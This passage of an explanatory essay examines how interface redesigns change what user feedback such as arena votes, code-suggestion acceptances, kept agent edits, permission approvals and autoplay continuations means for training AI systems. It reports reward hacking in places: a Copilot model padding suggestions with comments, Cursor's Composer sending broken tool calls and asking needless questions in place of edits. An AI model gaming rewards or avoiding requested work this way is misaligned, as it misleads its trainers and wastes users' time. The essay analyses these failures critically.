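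The association with bold text was also much weaker when visitors had asked at least one follow-up question, falling from 15.8% higher odds to 3.1% in the full analysis. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what each model can do, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that randomly changes the formatting while keeping the words the same. compar:IA's cache accidentally did something similar by changing how answers were delivered.

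The available buttons also affect what a vote can express. Ranking systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested this assumption on three sets of arena votes, in which 30–40% of contests ended in a draw. Ratings calculated without draws predicted the results 1–3% more accurately. A draw may therefore reflect the question more than the models. If the question is very easy, for instance, almost any two models will give acceptable answers.

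Chatbot Arena has separate options for "tie" and "both are bad", but compar:IA's final vote has only one option for equality, so a draw can mean that both answers were excellent or that both were terrible. When compar:IA replayed one stored answer and streamed the other, the share of voters who declared a draw fell by 9.8 percentage points, from 36%. Some people who would have called the answers equal apparently preferred the streamed one instead.

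The meaning of even a separate button for bad answers can change over time. Chatbot Arena added "both are bad" in April 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that the likelihood of visitors choosing it for the same pairs of unchanged models rose steadily, by 1.71 points a month, between May 2023 and August 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed level in 2024. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to people expecting more as they got used to better chatbots.

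They also checked whether redesigns could explain the trend. The code for the voting page changed 56 times during the period, and eleven of those changes were at least 50 lines long. Around the dates of these larger changes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points, the same as around 36 comparison dates. Redesigns therefore do not seem to have caused the long rise in that share.

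But the number of changed lines is a poor guide to what a visitor will notice, and some important changes happen outside the page's code. The fault that made compar:IA's replays appear instantly was in the server, so a similar search through its voting page's code could have missed it.

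## Accepted and rejected edits in the Cursor code editor

Unlike a visitor who votes in a chatbot arena, a programmer who accepts a piece of code has to work with it afterwards, so acceptance looks like good evidence that the code was useful. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, uses programmers' reactions to train two of its models, Tab and Composer. Tab suggests the next small change while someone types, and Composer is an agent that can carry out a whole task.

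With Cursor's Tab model, the main issue is how the choice of what to display affects the acceptance rate. With its Composer model, faults in the logging and reward rules caused the reward to diverge from what users wanted. Cursor has not reported that an interface redesign harmed the training of either model. Code editors have changed how people approve edits, but nobody has published a measurement of how this affected training.

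### When a suggestion is worth showing

A programmer can accept Tab's suggestion by pressing a single key, or ignore it and type something else. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor treats each acceptance or rejection as a reward signal, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an account by a team that tried to reproduce the method.

The reward rule also has to cover the option of showing nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

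0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion below that point. In general, the threshold is the penalty for a rejection divided by the sum of that penalty and the reward for an acceptance. A company that finds its suggestions too intrusive can raise the penalty.

A fixed threshold treats all suggestions as equally valuable. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived one from the programmer's time instead. In simplified form, showing a suggestion saves time if the chance of acceptance is above:

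(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) ÷ (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

Suppose a short suggestion takes 2 seconds to check and 4 to edit, and the programmer would need 12 seconds to write the code. With no waiting time, the suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 2 ÷ (12 − 4), or 25%. For a long function that takes 10 seconds to check, 20 to edit and 120 to write, the threshold is 10%. A rule that hides everything below 25% would therefore hide some long suggestions worth showing. But Mozannar and colleagues could not predict even the checking time well from the logs of GitHub's assistant Copilot, so in practice they relied on the chance of acceptance.

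### Fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate

In 2025 Cursor reported that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher accept rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. But if the new model had more opportunities, for instance because its users typed more, it could have produced fewer accepted suggestions per opportunity than the old one.

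The improvement may still be worthwhile, because programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to deal with. The table shows the effect for an invented old accept rate of 30%. It also shows a filter that Mozannar and colleagues tested on past Copilot data.

| | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tab, old model | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Tab, new model | 790 | 303 | 487 | 38% |
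| Copilot, no filter | 1,000 | 225 | 775 | 22.5% |
| Copilot, with the filter | 471 | 179 | 292 | 38% |

The Copilot data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft. The filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in the test set, of which programmers had rejected 91.3% and accepted 8.7%. It would therefore have raised the accept rate but hidden about a fifth of the accepted suggestions. The paper gives the new rate as 45.6%, but its own figures work out to about 38%. Its formula treats the figure for lost acceptances as a share of accepted suggestions, when it is a share of all suggestions.

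Hiding weak suggestions can raise the acceptance rate without changing what an acceptance means. Programmers may still be just as likely to accept a suggestion they find useful, but a larger share of the suggestions they see is useful. A team that compared the rates before and after the change without knowing about the filter would wrongly conclude that the model had become better at writing code. This is a practical concern because GitHub added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot after seeing the research.

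### A pause before the suggestion

The timing of suggestions also affects how often developers accept them. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) studied nine developers who used a coding assistant in their daily work. At first the assistant made a suggestion after every keystroke, and developers accepted 4.9% of them. When it waited for a pause of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, developers accepted 15.4%. In a third phase, the software adjusted the delay automatically, and acceptance reached 18.6%.

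A drop in instant dismissals explains very little of that rise. With no delay, developers dismissed 453 of the 5,460 suggestions within 0.3 seconds, which the researchers took to mean they hadn't read them. Excluding these would raise the accept rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. A more likely explanation is that developers typing a line of code passed over several suggestions before stopping to consider one, and each suggestion they passed over counted as a rejection. The phases also ran one after another, so the developers may have become more used to the tool or moved on to different work.

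In the third phase, developers' feedback changed the interface that produced it. The delay before a suggestion appeared became shorter when a developer had accepted many suggestions in the last minute and longer when they had accepted few. The formula treated a minute with no acceptances or rejections as if the developer had rejected everything. Because the delay could change, the meaning of a rejection could vary from minute to minute. The log recorded the delay for each suggestion, so a researcher could compare suggestions that appeared after similar waits.

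Tools also define rejection differently. In the Copilot data, continuing to type counted as a rejection. RLinf counted a suggestion as rejected if the user made another edit or did not press Tab within 10 seconds, so a careful reader who took 11 seconds would count as not wanting it. RLinf's published training results do not test this rule, because an AI judge was used in place of users.

Even when the delay and definition are fixed, acceptance depends on what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers labelled their own activity at each point, such as thinking about their code or checking a suggestion. When Mozannar and colleagues used these labels to predict acceptance, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 83.6%. A reward based only on the click gives the same score to a bad suggestion and a good one that the programmer ignored while reading something else.

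### From acceptance to code that stays

Training for acceptance can also favour short suggestions. The first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution, so a model can get more acceptances by suggesting code one piece at a time.

Mozannar and colleagues took the correct solutions to 164 programming problems and cut each one off at every possible point, from the first fragment to the full answer. They used a model trained on Copilot acceptances to pick the version that a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the version it picked ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single fragment, such as the word "return". Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which could partly explain these results.

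GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot. It had optimised the original version for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. In October 2025, GitHub announced in *The road to better completions* that it also optimised for "accepted and retained characters", meaning suggested text that the programmer accepts and then keeps. Its new model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

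Fragments score lower on the newer measure, which also discounts code that someone accepts and then deletes. But when GitHub optimised for length, an early version of its model learned to pad suggestions with comments, much as Meta's chatbot learned to write farewells that earned hearts. GitHub described the padding as reward hacking, and added limits on comments and a penalty for unnecessary ones.

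Codeium, a maker of coding assistants, proposed counting the characters it contributes per opportunity. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, an undated company post, multiplies five quantities:

1. the share of opportunities in which the assistant tries to make a suggestion;
2. the share of those attempts that reach the screen;
3. the share of displayed suggestions that the user accepts;
4. the average number of tokens, or pieces of text, in an accepted suggestion;
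5. the average number of characters in a token.

Codeium tested a larger model that raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points. But the model was slower, so programmers had often moved on before a suggestion appeared, and the number of characters per opportunity fell. The acceptance rate alone would have made the slower product look better. Nick says that nobody can game characters per opportunity, but the measure would still reward long, useless comments if programmers accepted them.

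The 1% estimate for Cursor's new Tab model covers only the first three quantities. Without the length of accepted suggestions, readers cannot tell whether the model contributed more code.

### Retraining Composer every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. It trains mainly in simulated coding sessions (Cursor Research Team, 2026, *Composer 2 Technical Report*). But these sessions leave out the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the results, and people are harder to simulate than computers.

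Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases the new version. Cursor first used this approach for Tab.

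Cursor uses data mostly or entirely from the current version of Composer, so it is less likely than Chai to mix feedback from old and new screens. But if Cursor changed a default, users' changed behaviour could influence the model the same day, before anyone had checked what it meant.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues did not publish the underlying rates, the number of users or any margins of error, so it is unclear how large or certain these gains are. Users' waiting time also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because the agent was faster, even if its code was no better.

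An edit that stays in the code is better evidence that the edit was good than a click on "accept", because the programmer has had time to find problems and remove it. But programmers also leave edits in place because they haven't read them. Cursor did not say how long an edit had to stay in the code to count.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two failures that began with rules that excluded some outcomes from the reward. The first involved *tool calls*, the structured requests an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which is a common way to clean data. Composer therefore never received a negative reward for invalid calls, and it learned to send them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

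Discarding broken calls from the training data encouraged them even though it didn't reward them, probably because genuine attempts at hard tasks often failed. Training made those attempts less likely but did not discourage broken calls, which could then take up a growing share of the model's responses. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. It did not say how it had noticed the broken calls.

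The second failure was subtler because clarifying questions are often useful. An agent asked to make a website faster, for example, may need to ask which page is slow. But part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, even when questions were no longer helpful. Without a fix, Composer would have made far fewer edits.

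Cursor noticed this through monitoring, and its post includes a chart of how often Composer made edits over time. The company changed the reward function to stabilise that rate but did not publish the old or new formula.

Giving no penalty for inaction makes more sense for Tab than for Composer. A programmer who gets no suggestion from Tab keeps typing, so a reward of zero is close to the actual effect on the programmer. Someone who has asked Composer to change a file is waiting for that change, and an unnecessary question wastes their time. Tab can still show too few suggestions, because its log doesn't record when it failed to show a good one.

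One measure in Cursor's A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the code, could have improved as Composer became too cautious. If the model avoided its riskiest edits, a larger share of the rest would probably stay. The problem might show up in dissatisfied follow-ups, but a user who patiently answers a needless question may not sound dissatisfied. The total number of edits is a useful check because it doesn't depend on users complaining.

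Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to do undetected when real people use the model, and that each attempt becomes something like a bug report. This is true of failures that users notice or engineers monitor, but it applies less to code that looks fine and fails months later, because by then the model has already been rewarded.

The Cursor Research Team also monitored Composer 2 for unwanted habits during simulated training. The model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times used only terminal commands instead of its other tools. The team added rewards to discourage such behaviour, and also tests whether the model avoids editing code when a user has only asked a question. That test helps catch an overeager agent, but an agent that never edited anything would also pass, so the result needs to be read alongside the edit rate.

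### Edits that are already in the file

Code that Tab suggests enters the file only if the programmer accepts it. Agents now often edit the file first and ask for review afterwards. In March 2025, GitHub (2025) named the review buttons for Copilot's edits in Visual Studio Code "Keep" and "Undo" to better reflect what was happening to the file. Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that edits awaiting review are already saved to disk, so they take effect if the programmer runs the program.

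This changes what happens when a programmer does nothing. An unreviewed edit stays out of the code if the tool requires approval first, but stays in if the tool applies edits before review. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, of which 60 are good, and the programmer reviews 70 of them and always judges correctly.

| Invented figures | Tool asks first | Tool applies edits first |
|---|---|---|
| Good edits approved after review | 42 | 42 |
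| Bad edits rejected after review | 28 | 28 |
| Unread edits left in the code | 0 | 30, of which 18 are good |
| All edits left in the code | 42 | 72 |
| Share of those that are good | 100% | 83% |

The number of edits that remain rises by 71%, although neither the agent nor the programmer has improved. An edit's survival is now weaker evidence that someone approved of it, much as a video view became weaker evidence after autoplay. A click on "Undo" is still good evidence in this example because it always follows a review.

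An edit marked as kept has not always been reviewed either. Visual Studio Code automatically keeps edits when a programmer stages them, which means selecting them for the next saved version of a project. An optional setting in one older type of session also keeps edits after a countdown. Cursor has a similar setting that accepts edits when the programmer commits them, or saves them to the project's history, although it fails according to *Auto-Accept on Commit does not Work*, a bug report on Cursor's forum.

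Some programmers review the code elsewhere. In a Cursor forum thread from September 2025, leoing (2025) wrote that they always reviewed changes in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, and found it confusing to have to press "Keep all". Another user in the thread never clicked the button and just committed the changes. The lack of a click from either user does not mean that they rejected the edit, and a click may only mean that they wanted to clear the screen.

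Cursor has also changed how much code one review covers. In *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, a user complained about a single button for reviewing 1,181 added lines and 413 deleted ones. The user wanted to accept or reject each change separately, as before. Someone, apparently on Cursor's staff, replied that separate controls still existed but that the default in the new Agent Window had moved towards reviewing a whole session.

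This interface change could alter what an acceptance means. Another user in the thread wrote that the agent often got 90% of the code right but made one or two changes that they needed to reject. If such a user accepts the whole session and corrects the mistakes later, a log of the click alone would show the mistakes as approved. Cursor has not said whether it trains on these clicks. Its published measure of whether edits stay in the code would reflect the corrections if the user made them soon enough.

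Users can't always tell which actions need their approval. The reply in that thread said that turning off a setting called Auto-Run should make the agent ask before applying changes. But a reply to Akrm_Al-Hakimi in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode* said that Auto-Run controls terminal commands and certain other tools, not file edits. The two replies may describe different versions of the product.

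### Approval without a person

Agents also ask for permission before they act, for instance to run a command. Users who approve these requests aren't judging the finished code, but their approvals show how little information a routine click can carry. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of proposed plans.

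When people approve 97% of requests, an observer can learn very little from an approval. Even if people approved every action they wanted, an approval would raise the estimated chance that they wanted the action by a factor of only about 1.03, for example from 90% to about 93%. The rare rejections could be much more informative.

From 14 August 2026, Claude Code no longer asked for these approvals by default in new sessions on several plans. Instead, an automatic classifier decided which actions to allow. Many experienced users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

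Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, so interruptions could replace some of the information that approvals used to provide. But people interrupt for other reasons too. In 7% of the interruptions Anthropic classified, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

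A log can at least record who or what gave the approval. Anthropic's logs for Claude Cowork, another of its agents, have one field for the decision (accept or reject) and another for its source, which can be a configuration setting, an automatic script or the user. Analysts can use the source field to exclude automatic approvals when measuring human judgment, but it cannot show whether a person read the request before approving it.

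### Counting acceptances when nobody accepts

GitHub now measures agents' work separately because agents do not follow a "suggest then accept" process. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* includes a sample record in which an agent added 2,342 lines and deleted 947, with no acceptances. Programmers had nothing to accept, so the zero is not a sign that they disliked the code.

Counting agents' edits with ordinary suggestions would also distort the average acceptance rate. Suppose a team accepts 300 of 1,000 suggestions, and then an agent makes 345 edits that need no acceptance. Dividing the 300 acceptances by all 1,345 suggestions and edits would lower the rate from 30% to 22%, even if programmers treated suggestions the same as before. GitHub's dashboard avoids this by calculating its acceptance rate only for code completions, the suggestions that appear as someone types.

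GitHub's broader count of acceptances includes several chat actions, such as inserting code into a file or clicking the Copy button, but its definitions exclude copying with a keyboard shortcut. If a redesign made the Copy button easier to find, acceptances could rise without anyone using more of the code. Someone might also copy code to ask a colleague what is wrong with it.

Changes to the logging code can also change the numbers. Until July 2026, the reports always gave zero for the lines Copilot suggested through its command-line tool, even when it had suggested some. GitHub announced a correction in *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), and newer versions of the tool also stopped counting some edits twice. The field names for suggested lines stayed the same, so comparing June with August is as misleading as comparing YouTube views from before and after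 the change in how they were counted.

### One verdict for hours of work

Cursor expects the feedback Composer receives to change again as tasks get longer. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to work more in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. They think feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

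Most work with agents was still much shorter at the start of 2026. Anthropic found that a typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns had grown substantially, with the top 0.1% rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

A programmer judging the finished result can run the program and see whether it works, which is difficult after seeing one line of a larger change. An agent judged this way would also have less to gain from splitting its work into pieces that are easy to accept. But users' responses are noisy, so Cursor already needs large batches of data, and collecting them would take longer if feedback were rarer.

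It would also be harder to tell which part of the task led to the reward. In its simulated training, the Cursor Research Team applies the final reward to everything Composer wrote during a long task, including the summaries it uses to keep track of its work. If Cursor did the same with users' verdicts, nine good edits and one serious mistake could all receive the same negative reward. Over many tasks, the model could still learn which kinds of edit tend to lead to success, but a user rejecting the one bad edit would have identified the mistake immediately.

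## How a change in meaning is detected and corrected

A log by itself is little help in telling whether users' opinions have changed or the interface has changed how they act. In the invented autoplay example, 60% of viewers liked an episode. With a play button, 80% of those who liked it and 20% of the others continued to the next episode, or 56% of all viewers. If that figure later rises to 68%, it could mean that 80% of viewers now like the episode and the two groups continue at the same rates as before. It could also mean that opinions are unchanged, but a new screen leads 86% of those who liked the episode and 41% of the others to continue.

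Both explanations satisfy the same equation:

continuation rate = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*

Here *v* is the share of viewers who liked the episode, *a* is the share of those viewers who continue, and *b* is the share who continue among viewers who didn't like it. The log records only the overall continuation rate, so *v*, *a* and *b* all remain unknown.

A larger jump can rule out liking as the only cause. At the old percentages, an episode that everybody liked would reach only 80%, so a rise to 85% means that the screen, people's habits or the logging code must have changed too. But the new meaning of continuing is still unknown, because different values of *a* and *b* can produce the same 85%. If 60% of viewers still like the episode, *a* and *b* could be 95% and 70%. Both could be 85%, and continuing would then be no evidence either way. They could also be 75% and 100%, and continuing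 would then be a sign that the viewer *disliked* the episode.

Psychologists have the same problem when they compare questionnaire scores. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) explain in *Measurement Invariance* that people's answers must relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group and on every occasion. For feedback signals, this means *a* and *b* must be the same on both screens. Strict invariance rarely holds, and researchers often compare averages anyway. Van De Schoot and colleagues cite a study of soldiers' posttraumatic stress before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The soldiers' thresholds for choosing particular answers had shifted, so the study recommended treating the before and after scores as measures of two separate things.

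### Alarms on sudden jumps

The easiest way to notice a change is to compare a model's predictions with what users do, as Sculley and colleagues recommend. On the day autoplay starts, a model trained on data from the play button would predict that 56% of viewers continue, but 85% would. Comparing each device or country separately helps locate the change. If only the phone app has autoplay, the gap will appear only on phones.

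Such an alarm does not identify the cause. It stops once the model has retrained on the new data, and it may never sound if a company introduces autoplay slowly enough for the model to keep up. It would also miss a change that leaves the average the same, as MovieLens's introduction of half-star ratings may have done.

Alerts should also cover apparent improvements. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on Microsoft's MSN home page, where a button that used to open the Outlook.com website opened the computer's mail program instead. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button beside it rose by 27%. But retention and satisfaction measures did not change significantly, and the extra clicks on the mail button declined daily. The researchers believe that confused users kept clicking in the hope that the button would work as before. If so,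 many clicks now indicated confusion instead of a request for email. Microsoft ended the experiment early, and its system now sends alerts about unexpectedly large changes in either direction.

If an action is recorded more often after an interface change, a temporary rise suggests confusion or novelty, but a lasting rise does not show that the action has kept its meaning. For example, autoplay keeps starting episodes for as long as it is on, whether or not the viewer chose them.

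Ratios need particular care. In another MSN experiment, Microsoft moved a group of links higher up the page. Clicks rose by 74%, but the number of displays rose by 200%, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. A team that treats this share as a measure of quality would wrongly conclude that the links had become less interesting. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting both counts alongside the ratio.

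### Splitting a prediction into parts

Koren went a step further with the Netflix ratings by separating people's general rating habits from their match with particular films. Google uses a more elaborate split for YouTube Shorts, which Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, describe. Their model predicts several kinds of feedback, including watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers. In simplified form, it adds two parts on the log-odds scale, which uses the natural logarithm of the odds:

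log-odds of an action = baseline + advantage

The baseline depends only on the video's length, the user's general habits and the circumstances of the session. The advantage comes from an estimate of how much this user values this video. The researchers train the baseline separately so that the advantage accounts only for what the baseline cannot explain. In their results, predicted watch time rises with video length, but the part of the value estimate that reflects watching stays roughly flat.

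A team could add the interface version to the inputs of such a baseline, although Chang and colleagues do not list it among theirs. If the baseline then jumped on the day of a redesign while the advantage stayed level, the jump would more likely reflect a change in users' habits than better recommendations.

However, the result depends on what the modeller puts in each part. If autoplay runs only on series, and people also like series more than films, the baseline would absorb some of that real preference along with the effect of autoplay. Such a split can suggest an explanation, but confirming it takes other evidence.

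### The same item on two screens

Comparing the same item under both interfaces rules out a change in the items as the cause of a difference in feedback. The comparison of identical texts in compar:IA did this. A streaming company could do the same by comparing how often viewers continue after the same episode on televisions with autoplay and on older ones without it.

The remaining difficulty is that different people may use the two screens. Survey researchers face the same problem when they collect some answers online and others in person. According to *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys* (Hox, De Leeuw and Zijlmans, 2015), people may answer the same question differently just because of how it is presented. But people who answer online may also hold different views from those who agree to an interview, so researchers have to separate the two effects. Likewise, owners of old televisions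 may enjoy the episode more or less than owners of new ones.

An item's position on the screen also affects clicks. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) studies pages like Netflix's, with several rows of titles that users can swipe through. Eye-tracking data showed that even among titles people had looked at, the chance of a click depended on position. A redesign that moves a title can therefore change how often people click it, even if just as many people see it.

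### Keeping some users on the old interface

A *holdback* keeps a randomly chosen group of users on the old interface after a launch, so that differences between users don't distort the comparison. On average, the two groups like the episode equally, so if 56% of one group and 85% of the other continue, the difference measures the effect of autoplay. The holdback also measures that effect after the novelty has worn off.

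When a company changes the interface and the algorithm together, it needs an extra test group to separate their effects. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) tested a recommender that users can steer with feedback buttons. One group got the new buttons without the system behind them. Clicks on the interface rose by 3.30% with the buttons alone and by 2.90% with the full system, but the buttons alone did not significantly improve feed quality. Without the extra group, the rise in clicks could have looked like a benefit of the new algorithm.

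Even a perfect holdback is not enough to determine what an action means. It gives one equation for each screen, and the two equations have five unknowns: *v*, which is the same for both screens, and a separate *a* and *b* for each screen.

A tempting shortcut is to compare people who continued in one group with people who continued in the other. This can mislead badly, because autoplay changes who belongs in each category. In the invented example, nobody's opinion of the episode changes, yet both categories appear to become less satisfied:

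| Share who liked the episode | Play button | Autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who continued | 86% | 67% |
| Viewers who stopped | 27% | 20% |
| All viewers | 60% | 60% |

This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which every subgroup shows a trend that the whole population does not. Autoplay moves 290 people from the stopping group to the continuing group, and 31% of them liked the episode. That share is higher than in the group they leave (27%) but much lower than in the group they join (86%), so the move lowers the share in both groups. Dmitriev and colleagues found the same pattern in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Because a new ranking algorithm changed who saw a certain kind of extra link, it seemed to raise the number of sessions per user both among people who saw the links and among people who didn't, but not in the two groups combined.

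Logging problems can also spoil a randomised comparison. Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones and saw unexpected changes in the share of calls that connected. The new notifications kept the app running for a few seconds longer, which gave it time to send Microsoft more of its stored records of the same behaviour. Autoplay could have a similar effect by keeping an app open, so a careful team would compare the phone's records with those on the server.

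Holdbacks are also less reliable when the recommender keeps learning. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a model learns mainly from the majority of users, whose behaviour reflects the system they use. The paper is mostly about small groups that try something new, but the argument also applies to a small group that keeps the old screen. If 99% of viewers have autoplay, the remaining 1% will soon get recommendations from a model trained almost entirely on autoplay data. The difference between the groups then includes the effect of giving the 1% less suitable recommendations. Training a separate model for the holdback would avoid this, but there may be too little data to train it well.

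### Adding an anchor measure

To find *a* and *b*, a team needs to know which viewers liked the episode. The most direct way is to ask a random sample of viewers in both groups, including those who didn't continue. If 1,000 autoplay viewers answer honestly and 600 say they liked it, the team can count how many of those 600 continued and how many of the other 400 did.

A sample of that size gives a good estimate for common actions but a rough one for rare ones. Continuing has a true strength of 1.36 as evidence of liking, and the estimate would probably fall between about 1.3 and 1.5. Stopping has a true strength of 6 as evidence of not liking, but the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 4 to 9, because only about 30 people in the sample would have liked the episode and stopped.

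Some companies already collect suitable answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Meta gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. The survey showed that when Meta's earlier rules for recognising a user's interests identified a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the real matches, up from 45.4%.

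In an A/B test with over 10 million users, Meta's new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. This is better evidence of improvement than a rise in watch time. Meta does not say whether it has used the survey to check how a redesign changes the meaning of an action, but it could do so if it recorded which version of the interface each respondent used.

Surveys also have weaknesses. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes answers as "extremely sparse", which makes it hard to train a model on them. It also supports its questionnaire by showing that answers correlate strongly with what users do afterwards. This check is reasonable while the interface stays the same, but after a redesign the correlation could weaken because the actions have changed, even if the questionnaire still works.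 One person's answer also may not represent everyone watching. Participants in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* said they watched alone only a little over half the time.

Milli and colleagues use a button instead of a survey as the anchor. A simplified version of their method works on the autoplay example. Suppose the screen has a "Not for me" button that nobody who liked the episode clicks.

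1. The log shows 40 clicks, of which 28 come from the 850 viewers who continued and 12 from the 150 who stopped.
2. The team assumes that 400 viewers disliked the episode. The 40 clicks then imply that one in ten of them uses the button.
3. Multiplying the clicks by ten gives 280 viewers who disliked the episode but continued, and 120 who disliked it and stopped. *b* is therefore 280 out of 400, or 70%.
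4. The other 570 who continued must have liked it, so *a* is 570 out of 600, or 95%.

The calculation fails if viewers who continue are more or less likely to click the button than equally dissatisfied viewers who stop. To account for such differences on Twitter, Milli and colleagues compared notifications the company sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, assuming the algorithm's choices were more valuable. They warn that the estimate is rough because an algorithm trained to get clicks may increase them for reasons other than value.

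The team also has to assume what share of viewers disliked the episode. Milli and colleagues set the corresponding share at one half and argue that the choice matters little for ranking. It matters more when comparing two interfaces, because a wrong share distorts the estimates of *a* and *b*.

An anchor is useful only if the redesign leaves its meaning unchanged. If the new screen hides the "Not for me" button in a menu, or puts the survey in a pop-up that interrupts the next episode, the anchor's meaning changes too, and the team can't use it to check the other measure.

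However, only some signals need to stay the same. Psychologists often accept *partial* invariance, in which some questions work the same way across groups and others don't. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* compared parents' answers with their children's on this basis, following a suggestion that at least two questions per trait should work the same way for both. A team that has changed how episodes start might similarly rely on shares and hides, if it has good reason to think autoplay doesn't affect them.

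### Recording which screen people saw

Correction starts with storing the interface version alongside every event, including defaults such as whether autoplay was on. This takes little effort if a company does it from the start, but the information may be impossible to reconstruct later. Like the search fields proposed for Adobe Express, these records preserve what someone would need to interpret the event.

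The record should also go to everyone who uses the signal. Sculley and colleagues warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. A team that predicts continuations might correct its own model while another team keeps using the old predictions to decide which series to renew. Sculley and colleagues recommend labelling data sources so that software can trace everything that depends on them.

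"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" suggests keeping a frozen copy of an unstable signal until engineers have checked the new version. This works for something a computer calculates, such as a table that sorts words into topics, because engineers can keep using the old table. They can't do the same with people's responses to a screen that nobody sees any more. The nearest equivalent is a holdback, in which some users keep the old interface, and the company has to keep that interface working for as long as the holdback lasts.

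### Separate offsets and scales

Once the log includes the interface version, a model can treat the two screens differently. The simplest adjustment is an *offset*, which adds a fixed amount to every prediction for one screen. Adding a *scale* also changes how strongly the action depends on whether the user values the item.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between *metric* and *scalar* invariance. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, metric invariance means that a one-unit rise in the trait has the same effect on answers in every group, and scalar invariance also requires the answers to start from the same level. An offset is enough to correct a difference in starting level, but the model also needs a scale if the effect of the trait differs.

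Autoplay needs both in the invented example, as the log-odds show:

| | Play button | Autoplay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue if they liked it | 1.39 (80%) | 2.94 (95%) | +1.56 |
| Continue if they didn't | −1.39 (20%) | 0.85 (70%) | +2.23 |
| Gap between the two | 2.77 | 2.10 | |

Suppose a team knows the old percentages and that 60% of viewers still like the episode, but has no survey of autoplay users. It could fit a single offset of about 2.1 to account for the overall rise to 85%. This implies that 97% of those who liked the episode continue, and 67% of the others do too. Although these figures look close to the real ones, they make stopping about 11 times as likely among people who disliked the episode, when the true ratio is 6. The team would therefore overestimate how strongly stopping signals dislike. To fit the scale as well as the offset, the team needs an anchor measure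 on the new screen.

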